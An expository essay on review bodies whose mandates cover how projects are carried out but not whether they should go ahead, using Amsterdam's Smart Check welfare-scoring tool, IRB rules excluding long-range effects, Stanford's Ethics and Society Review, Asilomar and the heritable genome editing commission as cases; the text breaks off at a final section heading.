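# Narrow review mandates and the question of whether an AI system should exist

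## What a review body decides and what it can leave out

A review body is a committee, agency or office that examines a project and decides whether it meets some standard. Universities and hospitals run research ethics boards, governments appoint bioethics commissions and environmental agencies, and a growing number of companies and public offices employ people to review artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each body works under a review mandate, the rule that sets which projects it reviews, what it may consider and what it may decide. Many mandates cover how people carry out a project but not whether it should go ahead at all, which is the question of warrant. A body with such a mandate can do careful work for years without having to address that question.

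In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, software that would score every application for benefits and pick out the ones worth investigating. During an investigation, officials can demand an applicant's bank records, visit unannounced and hold up payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists who obtained the model and its data, describes how the city followed nearly all the advice on responsible AI. Its developers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace, left out gender, nationality and age, tested for bias, and reweighted the training data when the first version wrongly flagged too many non-Dutch applicants. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

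The city's public entry on the tool, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), gives a fair picture of what reviewers usually ask. It covers the data behind the score, equal treatment of different groups, accuracy in picking cases, needless investigations, the points at which a human steps in, and the risk left after safeguards. The city also stated the tool's purpose, to prevent unlawful payments and the debts that follow from them. But it argued that the tool was fair, effective and proportionate by comparing it with the city's own caseworkers, and in both cases the office would pick out claimants for investigation. The entry does not address whether the office should score people who apply for help at all, however well the score performs.

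The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, did take up that question. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the developers used this advice to remove potentially discriminatory variables from the model. Instead of stopping the experiment, the city went on to a pilot with real applications.

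### The parts of a review mandate

A mandate has six parts: a trigger, a unit of review, a set of admissible considerations, a comparator, a burden of proof and a set of available decisions. Any one of these can exclude the question of whether a system should exist, even if the other five leave room for it. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), from the research institute Data & Society, lists ten components drawn from impact assessments in other fields. These include public access and redress, which affect how well a body works more than what it may decide.

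The trigger is the event that sends a project to the review body. Data & Society warn that developers will shift their activities to fit whatever exemptions the trigger allows. In American cities the trigger is often a price. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities and found that staff in some cities could buy AI below a cost threshold, or start using a free tool, without telling anyone. A price threshold is a sensible way to exempt small purchases from review, but it works badly for free software that affects thousands of people. For example, the data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift".

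The unit of review is what reviewers judge, which may be a model, one use of it, one deployment, or a whole class of practice. Amsterdam's reviewers judged an algorithm. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the council still had to work out its view of profiling as such, which IJmker called "something you cannot put into a checkbox". If reviewers judge only single models, they can approve one after another while nobody examines the practice the models share.

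Admissible considerations are the facts and values that may count for or against a project. Accuracy and bias nearly always count. But an algorithmic system can do harm either by failing to work as specified or by working exactly as specified, which Data & Society call the "specification dilemma". A false match by a facial recognition system can put the wrong person in jail, and a system that never errs can still frighten people away from a demonstration. A reviewer who may weigh only errors cannot count that fear against the project.

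This part of the mandate also explains how a body can hold a veto that it may not use in some cases. American research ethics boards can disapprove a study, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge it produces. If board members find a study safe for its participants but dread what others will do with the results, they have the power to stop it but no permitted reason to do so. It is easy to check whether a body can refuse a project and forget to check which grounds it may use.

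The comparator is what reviewers measure the proposal against. Until 2007 Amsterdam's welfare department visited every applicant at home, and almost any scoring system looks restrained compared with that. The city measured Smart Check against its caseworkers' judgment, which was also the no-action option, meaning what happens without the project. That option can do harm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that dropping the tool sent the city back to a process that the city's own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The potential for harm is a good reason to include the no-action option in a review and study it properly.

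AI reviews can easily overlook such alternatives. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes an interview script for outside assessors, who must ask an organisation's leaders whether they formally assessed the system's value. The question about non-AI alternatives is an optional follow-up, to be asked if time permits. By contrast, in one case from Data & Society's report, consultants studying a plan for gas wells in Wyoming compared it with a smaller version and with no construction at all.

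The burden of proof determines who must prove their case and who loses if the evidence is unclear. In Amsterdam, the city in effect had to show that Smart Check was not biased. Accounts of the pilot disagree about whether Smart Check outperformed caseworkers, but they agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, and that doubt was enough to end the project. When the question was whether the tool was justified at all, the burden in effect fell on the objectors, and the work continued when they failed to persuade the developers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wanted the city to bear that burden too. He recommended stopping partly because nobody had sufficiently demonstrated that the tool was necessary or useful.

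Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, would write something like de Zwart's position into law. They observe that policymakers presume a firm's AI is legal and investigate only on suspicion. They propose the opposite presumption for high-risk systems, so that a developer would have to justify even the legitimacy of its purposes before launch. They grant that this standard may not seem workable now, and would start with the most troubling practices of the largest firms.

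Finally, a review body is limited by the decisions available to it. In a go/no-go decision, reviewers can refuse the whole project, but many AI reviews do not end in one. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, note that many assessments are questionnaires that count as complete once somebody has answered all the questions. They had 38 students fill in templates from the US CIO Council, the Canadian Treasury Board and Microsoft for imagined products, and the students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The shift and the class were small, and the researchers ran no significance tests, but the result suggests that filling in a form can leave people more worried, whether or not it gives them a way to act on their concerns.

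Even when a review can stop a project, its rules may limit which objections lead to that outcome. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) offers executives four actions, including "Stop". Under its decision rules, a prohibition leads to Stop, and a failure to show value can lead to it. A failure on risk or a veto leads to "Redesign". Someone who objects that the system will do harm can therefore send it back for changes, but would need a prohibition or a poor showing on value to end it.

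### The complaint in AI ethics

Around 2018, when companies and researchers were putting a great deal of effort into making biased systems fairer, writers on AI ethics complained that larger questions were being neglected. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that fixing bias had become a diversion from those questions. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes their list in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2019 essay for the LPE Project. It begins with "Which systems really deserve to be built?" and ends with who decides.

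Pasquale divided the field into two waves. First-wave researchers improve existing systems, for instance by making facial recognition more accurate on minority faces. Second-wave researchers ask whether anyone should use such a system at all, given how often governments use it for oppression, and who should govern it if they do. Pasquale did not see the two waves as opposed, at least not yet, because critics who slow a technology down give reformers time to fix it. In *Odd Numbers*, an earlier essay in Real Life, Pasquale admitted to having been "too focused on narrowly legalistic questions", such as how to reform Uber's system for rating and deactivating drivers.

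In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) analysed seven public statements on AI ethics, from bodies that included OpenAI, the industry-backed Partnership on AI and the police-equipment maker Axon. All seven presented "better building" as the way forward, and none offered not building as an alternative. The closest was the Toronto Declaration, a human rights document, which advises private firms to "consider not deploying" a system whose risks are too high or impossible to mitigate. Axon's chief executive made clear that the company's ethics board had no veto.

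However, a values statement is not a mandate, and organisations that exist to build AI were unlikely to recommend against building it. Greene and colleagues show what the drafters took for granted, but not what a body with legal powers would do.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, find that research still offers little visibility into decisions to pursue an AI system in the first place. They distinguish non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. Their cases also complicate the complaint about narrow review, because organisations give up on AI systems even where reviewers do not reject them, and they do so for varied reasons, many of them unrelated to ethics.

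### The division-of-labour defence

Defenders of narrow mandates can build on that by arguing that other people already decide whether a system is warranted. On this view, legislatures decide which purposes are lawful and deserve public money, funders choose among projects, buyers choose among tools, and customers can go elsewhere. Reviewers then make sure that the remaining projects are done properly. In line with this view, the National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) treats whether to adopt AI at all as a choice for state and local decision makers.

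There are good reasons for this arrangement. Voters can remove a politician who wants to score welfare claimants, but not a data protection officer. Training in statistics or privacy law gives a reviewer no special authority on how hard a city should look for fraud. Reviewers who could reject a project because of its purpose might also reject it because of their own politics, and different committees would then decide similar proposals differently. Even Data & Society, which wants much stronger assessments, accepts that an assessment may fail to establish its legitimacy where the public still disagrees about basic values.

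Amsterdam gives only limited support to the defence of narrow mandates. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023 after the reviewers had passed it, and the city council later agreed. But the council heard about the project only in the month set for the pilot's start, after years of work, and in IJmker's view it was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The alderman's reason was that the city could not exclude discrimination, which is a fault in how the tool worked. The project team wanted another year or so to continue testing and refining it, and if they had succeeded, that reason would have disappeared. Some council members shared the Participation Council's wider concerns, as openresearch.amsterdam reports, so they might have stopped it anyway, but they never had to make that decision.

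For the defence to hold for AI, five things would have to be true.

1. Somebody outside the review actually takes up the question of warrant, as opposed to merely having the power to. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, write that public agencies lack systematic processes for deciding early on whether to proceed. Buyers do refuse: the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed told many stories of turning AI down because it cost too much. A cheap system passes that test whatever it is for.

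2. They take it up before the commitment. The same employees had to sign contracts before they could get at systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several regretted the terms once harms appeared.

3. No easy route runs around them. Some city councils approve every procurement contract and others approve none, and a department can sometimes adopt another government's contract without negotiating its own. One city in the study sends even donated software through central review, so the gap is not inevitable. Seven cities, most of them found through personal contacts, cannot establish how common it is.

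4. The people with the power to decide do not mistake a reviewer's approval for an answer to their own question. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, said of the reweighted model: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

5. Where a market does the deciding, the people who bear the effects have some say in it. Welfare claimants do not buy fraud-detection software and cannot take their custom to another city hall. Better procedure may not satisfy them either. In research described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and left their basic rejection of it unchanged.

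## Research ethics boards and the exclusion of long-range effects

Ethics boards at American universities and hospitals, called institutional review boards (IRBs), have reviewed research under a narrow written mandate since 1981. They are therefore a good example of what happens when reviewers leave others to decide whether the work is warranted. The National Research Act of 1974 requires institutions that apply for federal health research money to have an IRB to protect the rights of human subjects. Human subjects are, roughly, people whom researchers interact with or obtain identifiable information about.

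An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no tie to the institution. Researchers submit their plan before they start, and the board can approve it, require changes or reject it. It can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. The institution may not go ahead with a study its board has rejected, so on paper an IRB can decide whether a study may proceed.

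IRBs rarely reject studies, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). This is weak evidence that boards are lenient, because a board can keep returning a plan until the researchers remove whatever it objected to. The rules do lean towards approval in one respect, since a single experienced member can review a low-risk study with all of the board's powers except the power to disapprove it. But even a board that often rejected studies could do so only on the grounds its rules allow.

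### The wording of the rule

Those grounds are in a federal regulation, 45 CFR 46.111, part of the rules that other agencies later adopted as the Common Rule. Paragraph (a)(2) deals with risk and has three parts.

Under the first part, risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to the benefits subjects can expect and the importance of the knowledge researchers can expect to gain. A dangerous study can therefore pass if its subjects might gain a great deal or if the knowledge matters enough.

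The second part limits the board to risks and benefits that result from the research itself. If a cancer patient would have had chemotherapy anyway, its side effects do not count against a trial the patient joins. The board therefore has to compare the research with a limited no-action option, which is what would happen to the subjects if they did not take part.

Under the third part, the exclusion, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example but does not define "long-range", so each board must decide how distant an effect must be to be excluded. The exclusion covers only risks and does not mention long-range benefits. There is some doubt about how strictly it binds, because it uses "should", while the board "shall" establish that the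 criteria for approval are met. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, treat it as a prohibition and write that only American research ethics committees are under one.

### From commentary to regulation

The exclusion began with the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which Congress created in 1974, partly to assess how well IRBs worked. The commission sponsored a survey of board members, investigators and subjects at 61 institutions, held three public hearings and published its recommendations in November 1978. Its formal recommendation on risk contained only the first part of today's paragraph, and the remark about long-range effects appeared in the commentary.

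In August 1979 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare moved that remark into a draft regulation. The exclusion in HEW (1979) was broader than the present one because it barred boards from considering "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", without the qualifier "long-range" or an example. Read literally, it would have kept boards from considering even a harm that followed within weeks of publication. The department presented the paragraph as carrying out the commission's recommendation and gave no separate reason for the exclusion.

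The commission's report and the draft together drew more than 500 comments. Over a third dealt with the requirements for review and approval, but only a few people wrote about long-range effects. Some found the provision unclear and wanted it deleted, and others agreed with it. The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, published its final rule in January 1981. HHS (1981) acknowledged the confusion and clarified the text by adding the words "long-range" and the example about public policy. The rule took effect that July.

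HHS better explained its decision to withdraw a related requirement in the draft, that boards judge whether a study's methods suited its aims. Many commenters objected that boards lacked the expertise, and some that the requirement could subvert academic freedom. HHS withdrew it on the grounds that peer review already assessed methods, but it did not name anyone else who would assess long-range effects.

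HHS wrote that an institution "need not conduct or sponsor research that it does not choose to" and may therefore refuse a study that its own IRB has approved. So a university, unlike its IRB, has had the power all along to ask whether a project is warranted, but it has no duty to use that power and no procedure for doing so.

Robert Schwartz, a legal scholar, suggested in 1983 that the exclusion was a response to the dispute over research on race and IQ. American academics had argued for much of the previous decade about whether to study racial differences in test scores, given what governments might do with the results. A board that could weigh effects on public policy might have blocked such work. This is Schwartz's inference, and HHS did not mention the dispute when it replied to the comments. The public-policy example is consistent with his theory but could equally refer to many other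 controversies.

### Society counts only as a beneficiary

Schwartz also argued that boards consider society when they weigh benefits but not when they weigh risks. They compare the risks to subjects with the benefits to subjects plus the importance of the knowledge, and that knowledge is important largely because of what people outside the study can do with it.

Suppose an ethics board could assign numbers to the harms and benefits of a trial of a new sleeping pill. The volunteers risk grogginess and the occasional fall, which the board scores as a harm of 2. They also sleep better for a month, which it scores as a benefit of 1. It scores the knowledge gained as a benefit of 5, because a great many people with insomnia might one day take the pill. The total benefit of 6 exceeds the harm of 2, so the board approves the trial.

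Suppose doctors would later overprescribe the pill and many patients would become dependent on it, a harm of 7. If the board could count that harm, the study would fail, because the total harm of 9 would exceed the benefit of 6. But the board must leave it out because dependence among future patients is a long-range effect of applying the knowledge, even though relief for those same patients is what made the knowledge important.

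Boards still have a decent reason to count the knowledge a study may produce. In many studies the subjects gain nothing, so a board needs some way to tell a risk taken for a useful result from a risk taken for a pointless one. On this reading, boards weigh the importance of the knowledge against the risks in order to protect subjects, and nobody meant that comparison to be a full account of what society gains and loses. This seems to describe correctly what IRBs are for. It also means that IRB approval is no evidence that a project is good for society, even though the board will have considered how society might benefit.

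A board could try to correct the imbalance by giving little weight to knowledge it expects people to misuse, but it would still be considering long-range effects.

### Two ways for AI research to avoid the question

For the sleeping pill, the omission does limited damage, because the Food and Drug Administration will later decide whether a company may sell the pill and can consider dependence then. AI research often has no such later review, and much of it never reaches an IRB.

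The first way a project can avoid review is by using existing data, since such work may not count as human subjects research. When HEW drafted the rules in 1979, it offered two lists of possible exemptions. Supporters of the broader list argued that almost all research on records and surveys carried little risk apart from breaches of confidentiality. Those who preferred the narrower list worried about such breaches, since someone could lose a job or be denied a loan if a record of alcohol abuse or mental disorder leaked. HHS eventually exempted broad categories of this research.

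A model trained on records can harm people who were never in them. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, give the example of a model that predicts which patients will suffer an adverse health event, which insurers could use to discriminate in coverage decisions. This could happen even if removing every name kept the patients in the training data safe.

Bernstein and colleagues write that Stanford University's IRB does not regard a study as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour, and that most AI research there goes ahead without IRB review. Levi and colleagues point out that the duty to seek review falls on publicly funded work, while private funders pay for most of the development of machine learning for health care. The limit to publicly funded work also dates from 1981. HEW had proposed to cover all human subjects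 research at any institution that took its research money, but most commenters opposed this, and the department's lawyers found no clear mandate for it in the statute.

Long-range effects can also escape review in studies that do recruit people, because the board protects those people, and harm to anybody else from later use of the results is outside its remit. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, described one such case in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robotic devices had done "a great job" on the risks to its research participants but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise once people wore the devices outside a laboratory. A conscientious researcher preparing for an IRB can easily overlook such problems, because the board will ask about the participants.

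### The case for keeping boards out of it

The most serious objection to a wider mandate is that it would threaten academic freedom. Some commenters on the draft rules thought that compulsory review of research that received no federal money would be a prior restraint that violated the First Amendment. Others feared that boards would stifle innovative research if they could judge its methods. Both groups were objecting to other parts of the draft, but their arguments apply more strongly to a board that could refuse a study because of what its results might lead people to do.

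Such a board could also become political. One commenter on the draft rules objected even to the ordinary comparison of risks and benefits, because it required a value judgment that would vary between boards. Boards would surely disagree more about a study's effects on policing or welfare than about a drug's side effects. Many people might approve of a board stopping research on race and IQ, but a board with different politics could stop research on discrimination.

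A wider mandate also raises concerns about competence. Waeiss and colleagues write that IRB members are inadequately trained, sometimes unfamiliar with the regulations they apply, and ill-equipped to anticipate downstream consequences. In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reported similar shortages of expertise, training and resources among the committees that review AI research. A wider mandate would also make review slower and more expensive.

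Shortages of skill and staff are as much a reason to improve boards as to keep their mandates narrow. More funding would not answer the objection that broader review threatens academic freedom, because a well-staffed board can suppress research as easily as an understaffed one, and probably more thoroughly. This objection is strongest when a study produces a finding that others may use or ignore. It is weaker when the project produces a working tool, such as a sensor that detects stress in office workers, because refusing the project is then closer to refusing a product than to suppressing an idea.

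In 2011 Alan Fleischman and colleagues accepted that IRBs should not settle these questions, but wanted an independent national advisory group to take them on. They observed that boards often consider social implications anyway, regardless of the regulations, and sometimes delay or prevent research as a result. Their proposal at least specified who should consider these questions instead of IRBs, which HHS had not done in 1981.

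### People outside the study

Others have tried to widen what IRBs consider without changing the exclusion. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, addressed harm to people who are not research subjects in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Its examples include a vaccine trial volunteer who may infect a partner and pesticide tests in a home that expose everyone who lives there. The committee recommended that IRBs identify and try to minimise any such risks that are greater than those of ordinary life.

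The Belmont Report, the National Commission's statement of ethical principles, lists society at large among those who may bear the risks of research as well as enjoy its benefits. The regulations did not go that far, and SACHRP did not recommend that they should. It considered the exclusion of long-range effects a useful boundary and drew it according to "causal proximity", meaning how directly the research causes the harm.

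The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. It says the institutional review board (IRB) should consider whether the study might stigmatise the families. The study might also lead officials to put such families under surveillance or send the boys to boot camps, but SACHRP considers those effects speculative and contingent, and outside the IRB's remit.

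The distinction is hard to apply even in SACHRP's own examples. If a study of adolescent suicides led insurers to refuse life insurance to the families, SACHRP would call the harm causally remote. Yet it lists discrimination over life insurance among the potential harms to relatives in a study of the genetics of dementia. In both cases, an insurer has to learn something from the research and act on it. SACHRP also lists discrimination against low-income applicants for medical residencies among the harms of a study of whether credit scores predict academic and professional performance. That harm arises only if somebody uses the scores to choose applicants, which looks very much like applying the knowledge gained.

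The distinction matters for AI because most of the harm from a predictive model comes when someone uses it. A strict reading of causal proximity leaves nearly all of that harm outside the board's remit, while the looser reading suggested by the credit-score example brings in a fair amount. Neither reading covers research on data that identifies nobody. SACHRP acknowledged that IRBs never see such research even though its findings can harm groups and communities, and left the problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

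In 2025 the *American Journal of Bioethics* published a proposal by Chapman and colleagues for large changes to IRBs so that they could deal with harms to groups. In an editorial in the same issue, Waeiss and colleagues shared the concern but opposed the changes. They argued that IRBs are already overburdened and that there is still no strong evidence that complying with them protects even the participants.

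Their best argument concerns consent. A person who dislikes the risks of a drug trial can avoid them by staying out. But someone who declines to join a study because it may stigmatise their ethnic group is not protected if enough other members take part. Defining the group is also difficult, especially when researchers can create one by analysing data. This is a good reason not to rely on consent forms for group harms, but a weaker argument against letting a board consider them. It might even support board review, since people who cannot protect themselves by declining have more need of a board that can reject the study.

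The editorial proposes instead to cultivate researchers who take responsibility for the harm their work may do. Several of its authors help run a Stanford review that they offer as a model, but that review depends on compulsion more than the editorial suggests.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began with a rejected grant application. In an email about the application, Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) look at risks to human subjects, not risks to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, developed her remark into a plan for a new review. He and his colleagues needed a way to make researchers take part, since checklists and drop-in sessions reach only people who already care. AI researchers at Stanford often don't need IRB review, but they are usually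 looking for funding, so the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed an ESR.

Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows those principles. The organisers added this second part after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

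HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. Two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from further away. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the rating. The panel meets to discuss the hardest cases and decides which applicants must respond. A chair then works with those applicants, by email or in a meeting, until the panel is ready to make its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision.

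The ESR considered 41 proposals in its first year. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond, and three of those ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One of the smaller projects was a system for sensing stress at work without attaching anything to the body. The applicants, from medicine and electrical engineering, recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use it for surveillance, but did little more than promise to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The applicants replied by explaining how they would protect their data, but did not address what would happen once a company sold the technology. They finally promised to explain the privacy features of their design, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this appropriate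 to the level of risk and recommended the grant.

The ESR considered a wider range of harms than an IRB, which would have had no reason to bring up oppressive employers. Still, a paragraph in a journal article is unlikely to deter an employer who wants to monitor stressed workers. The panel asked whether the applicants had a reasonable plan for reducing the danger, and a project can pass that test without anyone deciding whether offices should have stress sensors.

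Bernstein and colleagues' survey of the smaller projects is reasonable evidence that researchers will tolerate a review like the ESR, but weaker evidence that it changes what they build. They heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Among the respondents, 58% thought the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again, although some only if they had to. Of the six respondents whom the panel had asked to respond, four (67%) reported an influence. In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name something concrete that they had changed, and one team was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. The organisers had not measured what people thought beforehand, and a few researchers had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review.

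One medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped with the hard part, which was judging "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". Panel members disagreed about how readily they should recommend rejection. The organisers regard rejection as a last resort and would like the panel to behave more like coaches than gatekeepers.

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has since grown to cover over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, with over $67 million in combined funding, according to a Stanford HAI (2024) submission to the National Science Foundation. Reviewers found a risk of bias in 80% of the projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. Under the process described in the submission, if no feasible safeguard is enough for the level of risk, the ESR explains to the team why it believes the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and informs the funder. This is a judgment,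 or close to one, on whether the project is warranted. The submission does not give the number of such judgments or mention any project that lost its funding.

It describes a project where safeguards were hard to find. The researchers wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and realised while writing their statement that others could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel urged them to go further, so they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then returned to the ESR voluntarily, which prompted it to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review had no formal veto, but it influenced these researchers, who were willing to be persuaded.

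HAI still required a statement from applicants for its 2025 seed grants. The Stanford Daily has reported that the ESR also takes requests from outside the grant process and has begun to expand into other areas of engineering and technology. According to Waeiss and colleagues, the European Research Council runs a similar process and, for ethically complex projects, writes the researchers' promises into the grant contract. The ESR's organisers want other universities and firms to adopt their model. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, since reading 40 proposals with this much care is very different from reading 4,000, and Waeiss and colleagues fear that such a large review could become an ethics checklist.

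## Bioethics commissions and their terms of reference

An advisory commission is a panel that a government or a scientific academy appoints to study a subject and report back. Unlike with an IRB, researchers don't need its permission. The National Commission, for instance, could only recommend rules for IRBs. American presidents and Congress appointed six general bioethics commissions between 1974 and 2004, according to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Committees and Commissions*.

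A commission's scope comes from its charge, or terms of reference, a short text that the sponsor usually settles before the first meeting. A sponsor can exclude the question of whether doctors should use a technique, without forbidding anyone to discuss it, by asking only how they could use it safely. Officials who rely on the report will then get no guidance on whether doctors should use the technique.

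### What the Asilomar organisers left out

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium, on safety grounds, on two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, one kind would give bacteria new resistance genes, and the other would link the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA found in bacteria.

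The letter also called for a meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes its purpose as reviewing the science and discussing how to deal with "potential biohazards". The organizers invited people who were doing or planning such research, experts on its hazards, and others the session chairs picked. Of the 155 participants, 21 were journalists.

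The organisers listed "ethical and legal concerns" among the meeting's five subjects. But the National Academy of Sciences' programme, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), covers them only in a first-day talk on public policy and a session on the last evening. In that session, a lawyer was to touch on ethical issues "insofar as responsibility is concerned", and two more speakers were to cover legal liability and the enforcement of guidelines. The participants voted on their conclusions the next morning.

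The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants were worried about the weapons but feared an alarmist overreaction. They justified the omission by saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with the subject. This is the division-of-labour defence again, and it had some force for weapons because governments had at least agreed a treaty. It would not have worked for the genetic alteration of human beings, which the organisers also left out. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends", in a passage quoted by the campaign group GMWatch.

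Berg and colleagues report that by the end, the participants disagreed about how to assess the risks, but nobody challenged the recommendation that most of the research could proceed with suitable precautions. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed adequate containment, using both physical barriers and organisms less able to survive outside the laboratory. People who had come because they did this research were unlikely to conclude that it should not be done at all.

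The best defence of the narrow agenda is that it worked. When many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar twenty-five years later to meet historians, officials and ethicists, the consensus was that the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. This is plausible, since 155 people were unlikely to agree about human genetic engineering in four days. But the reunion's convener doubted, in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), that the same approach would suit gene editing, where the line between basic research and clinical use has virtually disappeared.

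### The commission on heritable genome editing

In 2018 a scientist in Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their own children. Chinese authorities later found that he and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents, and he went to prison. The organisers of an international summit held the week of his announcement called the news "deeply disturbing", and wrote in the same statement that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, meaning the steps from laboratory research to use in patients.

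The US National Academies of Medicine and Sciences and Britain's Royal Society then convened a commission of 18 experts from ten countries, which published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). Under the Royal Society's *Statement of Task*, the commission was to develop a framework of scientific, medical, regulatory and ethical requirements, "should society conclude such applications are acceptable". Its seven tasks included finding ways to detect unintended edits, weigh benefits and harms to the child and later generations, obtain consent and monitor the children over the long term. The commission could consider societal and ethical issues where they were "inextricably linked to research and clinical practice", but none of its tasks was to help society decide whether the applications were acceptable.

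The commission recommended that nobody attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably, which they could not yet do. If a country did decide to permit the practice, the National Academies and the Royal Society set four conditions for its first uses:

1. The editing is for a serious disease caused by a single gene, which they defined as one that causes severe illness or early death.
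2. It changes the harmful variant to a common one that is known not to cause the disease.
3. Nobody edits and transfers an embryo that did not carry the disease in the first place.
4. The parents have no other way, or only an extremely poor one, to have a genetically related child without the disease. "Extremely poor" means that 25% or fewer of their embryos would be unaffected and that they have already tried selecting a healthy embryo at least once.

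The commission was open about what it had left out. It wrote that a responsible pathway did not mean that clinical use should go ahead, and that the decision belonged to individual countries, whose lawmakers would make it after an informed public debate. Meanwhile, a World Health Organization committee was considering the wider social and ethical questions. Leaving these questions to named bodies was much better than the approach of the 1981 IRB rules, which made nobody in particular responsible for long-range effects. However, the commission also considered how to organise the public debate to be beyond its charge.

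British law on mitochondrial replacement shows that such a handover can work. The technique combines the parents' chromosomes with a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease carried in the mother's mitochondria. Britain permitted it after wide public discussion and years of research, and a regulator now approves each case. But Britain already had a regulator for fertility treatment, and many countries had no specific rules on heritable editing.

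The fourth condition also depends on a value judgment the commission said it was leaving to others. It compared editing with the parents' other chances of having a healthy child who was genetically related to them. Some opponents of editing would say that the parents should instead adopt or use donated eggs or sperm. The commission listed the value people place on genetic relatedness among the subjects for public debate. In the commission's defence, a country that had decided to permit editing would probably have accepted that value already. But a country still deciding could read the conditions as purely medical and miss the assumption behind them.

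### Whether "how" comes first

Some bioethicists think the commission took the questions in the right order. *Gene Editing* (2021), an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that nobody can judge whether gene editing is desirable without a model of what responsible use would look like. By contrast, an essay from The Hastings Center calls the acceptability of altering future generations' genomes the "logically and ethically prior question". The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut made the same point in the title of a 2019 Nature commentary, *Human genome editing: ask whether, not how*.

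The right order of questions depends on the objection. Someone who worries about accidental mutations or unequal access needs to know how clinics would select patients and who would pay. But someone who believes that no generation may redesign the next can reach a conclusion without seeing a protocol, and a better protocol will not change it. A commission that works only on protocols can address the first person's concerns but not the second's. It also makes the practice easier to adopt, because supporters now have a detailed plan.

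### Evans on the move from ends to means

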